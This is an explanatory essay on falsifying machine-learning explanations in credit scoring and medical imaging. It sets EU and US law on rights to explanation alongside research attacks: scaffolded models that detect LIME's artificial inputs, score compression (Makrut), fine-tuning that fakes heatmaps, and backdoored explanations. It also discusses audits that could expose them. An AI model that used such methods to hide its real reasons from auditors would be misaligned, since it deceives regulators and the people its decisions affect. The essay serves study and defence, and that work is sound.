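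The bank has another argument under the revised Article 111(2), which applies "this Regulation" to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt an unchanged credit model from Article 86 as well. But Recital 39 describes the exemption as a grace period for providers and mentions extra requirements and certification, so a court might decide that it doesn't cover a deployer's duty to explain a decision. Neither Recital 39 nor Recital 40 mentions Article 86.

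### Reasons under data protection and credit law

People in the EU can already ask for explanations of automated decisions about them. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

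The Court held that the customer could ask which procedures and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with €200 more income a month. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

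Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have a limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 could add most where a person makes the final decision based on an AI output, since the GDPR right centres on fully automated decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation would defeat that purpose, because the person would dispute a reason that played no part in the decision.

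In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant it has refused. The lender must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that they failed to meet internal standards. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

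The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. The 2022 circular also warned that post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a model after its training, only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from these two circulars, whatever their current standing.

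The reasons a lender gives an applicant can be based on explanation scores. The lender can compute SHAP scores for the application, take the four features that counted most against the applicant, and print a standard sentence for each. Anyone who manipulates the scores can then change which sentences are printed.

### Transparency in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The agencies advise manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. This advice isn't binding and doesn't include providing a heatmap.

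US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so a manufacturer can't avoid FDA oversight of it by adding a heatmap. The manufacturer may still add one because doctors want a way to check the result.

### A loan applicant

A loan applicant submits one form and receives one short list of reasons. If the applicant had to wait 30 days for each reply before applying again, AttaXAI's 50,000 queries would take about 4,100 years. The applications could also appear on the applicant's credit file and change the data the lender scores.

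An applicant who has been refused a loan has little to gain from attacking the explanation, because they want an approval rather than a different list of reasons. A broker who can request thousands of automated quotes could search for an attack more easily, but would probably also use those queries to find out how to get applications approved.

The lender has a stronger motive to falsify the reasons. If it turns people down because of their race, it will want the rejection letter to give a different reason.

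### An insider at a hospital

An evolution strategy better suits someone who can use a diagnostic imaging tool but doesn't have its weights. Suppose a reseller is trying to sell a hospital such a tool, which often relies on a label in the corner of the scan. The diagnoses in the demonstration are correct, but the heatmaps would reveal the reliance on the label. The reseller could alter the demonstration scans until the heatmaps highlight the lungs.

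The reseller has a copy of the tool and can leave it running without anyone watching the query log or other users' work slowing down. If the tool takes five seconds to analyse a scan and return a heatmap, 50,000 queries for one scan take about 69 hours. Twenty demonstration scans would take 58 days, or 12 days if the reseller stopped at 10,000 queries per scan and accepted a poorer match. The tool would still have to return its heatmap in a form that the search can use.

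It is less clear that the altered scans would look normal. Tamam and colleagues tested AttaXAI on photographs of everyday objects, and the noise it adds might show as grain in the smooth, dark areas of an X-ray, though doctors might take the grain for ordinary scanner noise.

An attack on a real patient's scan needs more access, because a hospital employee would have to obtain the scan, run the search, and replace the original before the tool and the doctor see it. The attack could cause a biopsy in the wrong place, which Ghorbani and colleagues worried about, without changing the diagnosis. But a person who can replace scans could also change the diagnosis, which would often do more harm. Hospitals can guard against both attacks by having the scanner digitally sign each image, so that software can detect any later change. A signature wouldn't protect the hospital in the reseller's demonstration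 unless the hospital insisted on using its own scans.

### A model's owner

The model's owner has the weights, so they don't need to search for an altered image. They can falsify the explanations for every input at once by changing the model.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, put two models behind one interface. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. The combined model is

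e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial

where f discriminates and ψ does not. For example, LIME might vary a loan applicant's features independently and create a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The detector recognises the record as artificial and passes it to ψ. Real applicants get their decisions from f, while LIME's explanation comes mostly from the answers of ψ.

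Researchers tested the attack on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. The discriminatory models relied on race or gender, but the attack could make LIME and SHAP rank a harmless feature as the most important. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

A regulator who inspected the code would find the detector and the second model. Makrut, an attack described in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), avoids this weakness because it changes a single model. The paper concludes that users can't rely on LIME even if they can verify that every answer came from the model in question. Makrut can make explanations uninformative for the whole model, hide the features behind unfair decisions, or produce a chosen explanation when the input contains a trigger.

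Makrut exploits the difference between a model's scores and its final labels. Suppose a model scores every applicant from one group 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. Group membership changes the score by 0.8, which LIME detects. If the owner changes the scores to 0.51 and 0.49, every decision stays the same, but the difference falls to 0.02. A harmless feature that moves the scores of LIME's artificial records by 0.1 could then rank first in the explanation.

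Owners can also attack methods that use the network's internals. Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers with a loss of the form

L(w) = classification loss + λ · map penalty

where w stands for the weights and λ sets the importance of the false map. In one version, the penalty is the squared distance between each image's map and a fixed mask, such as a frame around the edge.

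On 10,000 ImageNet photographs not used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned classifiers lost about two percentage points of accuracy, or one point when a correct answer anywhere in the top five counted. The table gives the share of maps that came close enough to the fixed mask to count as fooled. The LRP and Gradient maps come from a late layer of the network, so they are coarser than pixel maps.

| Network | Method the owner targeted | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Gradient fooled |
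|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

The table supports Heo and colleagues' emphasis on fooling one method also fooling others, but only for some pairs of methods. Networks manipulated against LRP usually fooled Gradient too, but those manipulated against Grad-CAM almost never fooled LRP. A regulator who computed maps with both Grad-CAM and LRP might notice that they conflict, although maps of unmanipulated networks also often differ between methods. The owner could respond by adding a penalty for each method the regulator might use.

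Swapping the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture worked clearly on VGG19 and nearly as well on ResNet50, but failed on DenseNet121. It is easier to make every map highlight the same useless region than to make a map show a specific false reason.

In another example, they trained a network to predict people's incomes, and its LRP explanations gave high scores to race and sex. After the manipulation, the accuracy was essentially the same but the high scores had disappeared. They imagine a developer who finds such a bias and hides it from the regulator instead of fixing it.

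A model's owner may also be the victim of an attack, because many companies pay someone else to train their models, and whoever controls the training can add a backdoor. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* demonstrates this on a classifier for Android malware. When a malicious app contains the trigger, the classifier labels it benign and the explanation highlights its benign features.

### Explanations between opponents

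A model's owner can choose among explanations even without an attack. A complex model has no single correct explanation, and the result depends on the method, its settings and the reference data, all of which the owner usually chooses. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes the explanations unsuitable wherever the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests.

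A lender might find that LIME ranks an applicant's postcode as the main reason for a refusal, while SHAP ranks their income first. Postcodes can stand in for race, so the lender sends the applicant only the SHAP result. The lender hasn't changed the model or falsified a calculation, and the applicant has no way of knowing that the other explanation existed.

A regulator could ask for enough access to check the explanation, but Bordt and colleagues point out that anyone with that access could examine the model's behaviour directly and would not need the explanation.

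A law could fix the explanation method and its settings in advance, which would prevent the lender from picking the most convenient result for each applicant. But the authority would have to justify its choice of method, and the model's owner could train a model to look fair under it. Statements about what would have changed the decision are easier to test. If a lender says that €200 more income would have led to approval, an auditor can check by submitting the altered application. But there may be many such statements for one refusal, so the lender can still leave out the most embarrassing one.

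The argument is much weaker when the people who explain the model are also trying to find its faults. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the network used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture, which helped it identify where the X-ray came from. The researchers wanted to know this and had no reason to choose a heatmap that made the network look good. They could also confirm the problem without the heatmaps, because the network often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals that weren't in its training data.

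Well-intentioned developers could still be misled by false maps if they debug their model with altered images from an outside supplier, much like the hospital in the reseller's demonstration. But they have the model's weights and can compute other maps, add noise or test the model on their own images.

### What an auditor needs to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. They want auditors to have white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work through a restricted interface or at a secure site, under legal duties of confidentiality.

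The attacks on models support much of their case. Slack and colleagues' detector is hard to see from outside but obvious in the code. White-box access isn't enough by itself, though, because Heo and colleagues' networks produce misleading maps even when an auditor has every weight and computes the maps correctly. The training records or an earlier copy of the weights would make that manipulation easier to find. The next table matches each kind of manipulation to checks that could reveal it.

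| Manipulation | Checks that could reveal it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| An altered scan | Compare it with the scanner's original | Stored originals and query logs |
| A second model for artificial records | Read the code, or compare real decisions across groups | Source code or decision records |
| Fine-tuned weights | Compare with earlier weights and other explanation methods | Weights and training history |
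| Scores that mislead LIME | Compare real decisions across groups | Decision records |
| A convenient choice of method | Recompute the explanation with other methods and settings | The model, the settings and any unreported results |

An auditor who suspects discrimination can often ignore the explanations and compare the decisions directly. Suppose a lender approved 80% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 60% of 1,000 from another, and the two groups had similar incomes and debts. Chance would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so it is not a plausible cause of a 20-point gap. None of the manipulated models above would hide this gap, because they keep their decisions almost unchanged.

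To run this test, the auditor has to know which differences between the groups are relevant to the loan and who belongs to each group. Outside mortgages and a few other cases, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, so examiners may have to estimate it from names and addresses. The test also can't show why a lender refused a particular applicant.

EU authorities will have some of the access that Casper and colleagues call for. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can request documentation and training data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if other tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Act's central enforcement body, to order operators under its supervision to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. According to the text from the Future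 of Life Institute, the office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. An explanation supplied by the operator would raise the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, so the power to order access is more useful than the power to order explanations.

### Real incidents

There seem to be no documented cases of these attacks outside research. This is weak evidence that none have happened, because the attacks leave the AI's decision unchanged and few organisations check whether their explanations are genuine.

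Lenders can also give wrong reasons without any attack. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had told some credit card lenders to test and validate how they chose the reasons in their refusal notices.

The closest precedent for a model that recognises an audit comes from the car industry. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Slack and colleagues' model similarly detects the artificial records that LIME generates and changes its behaviour in response.
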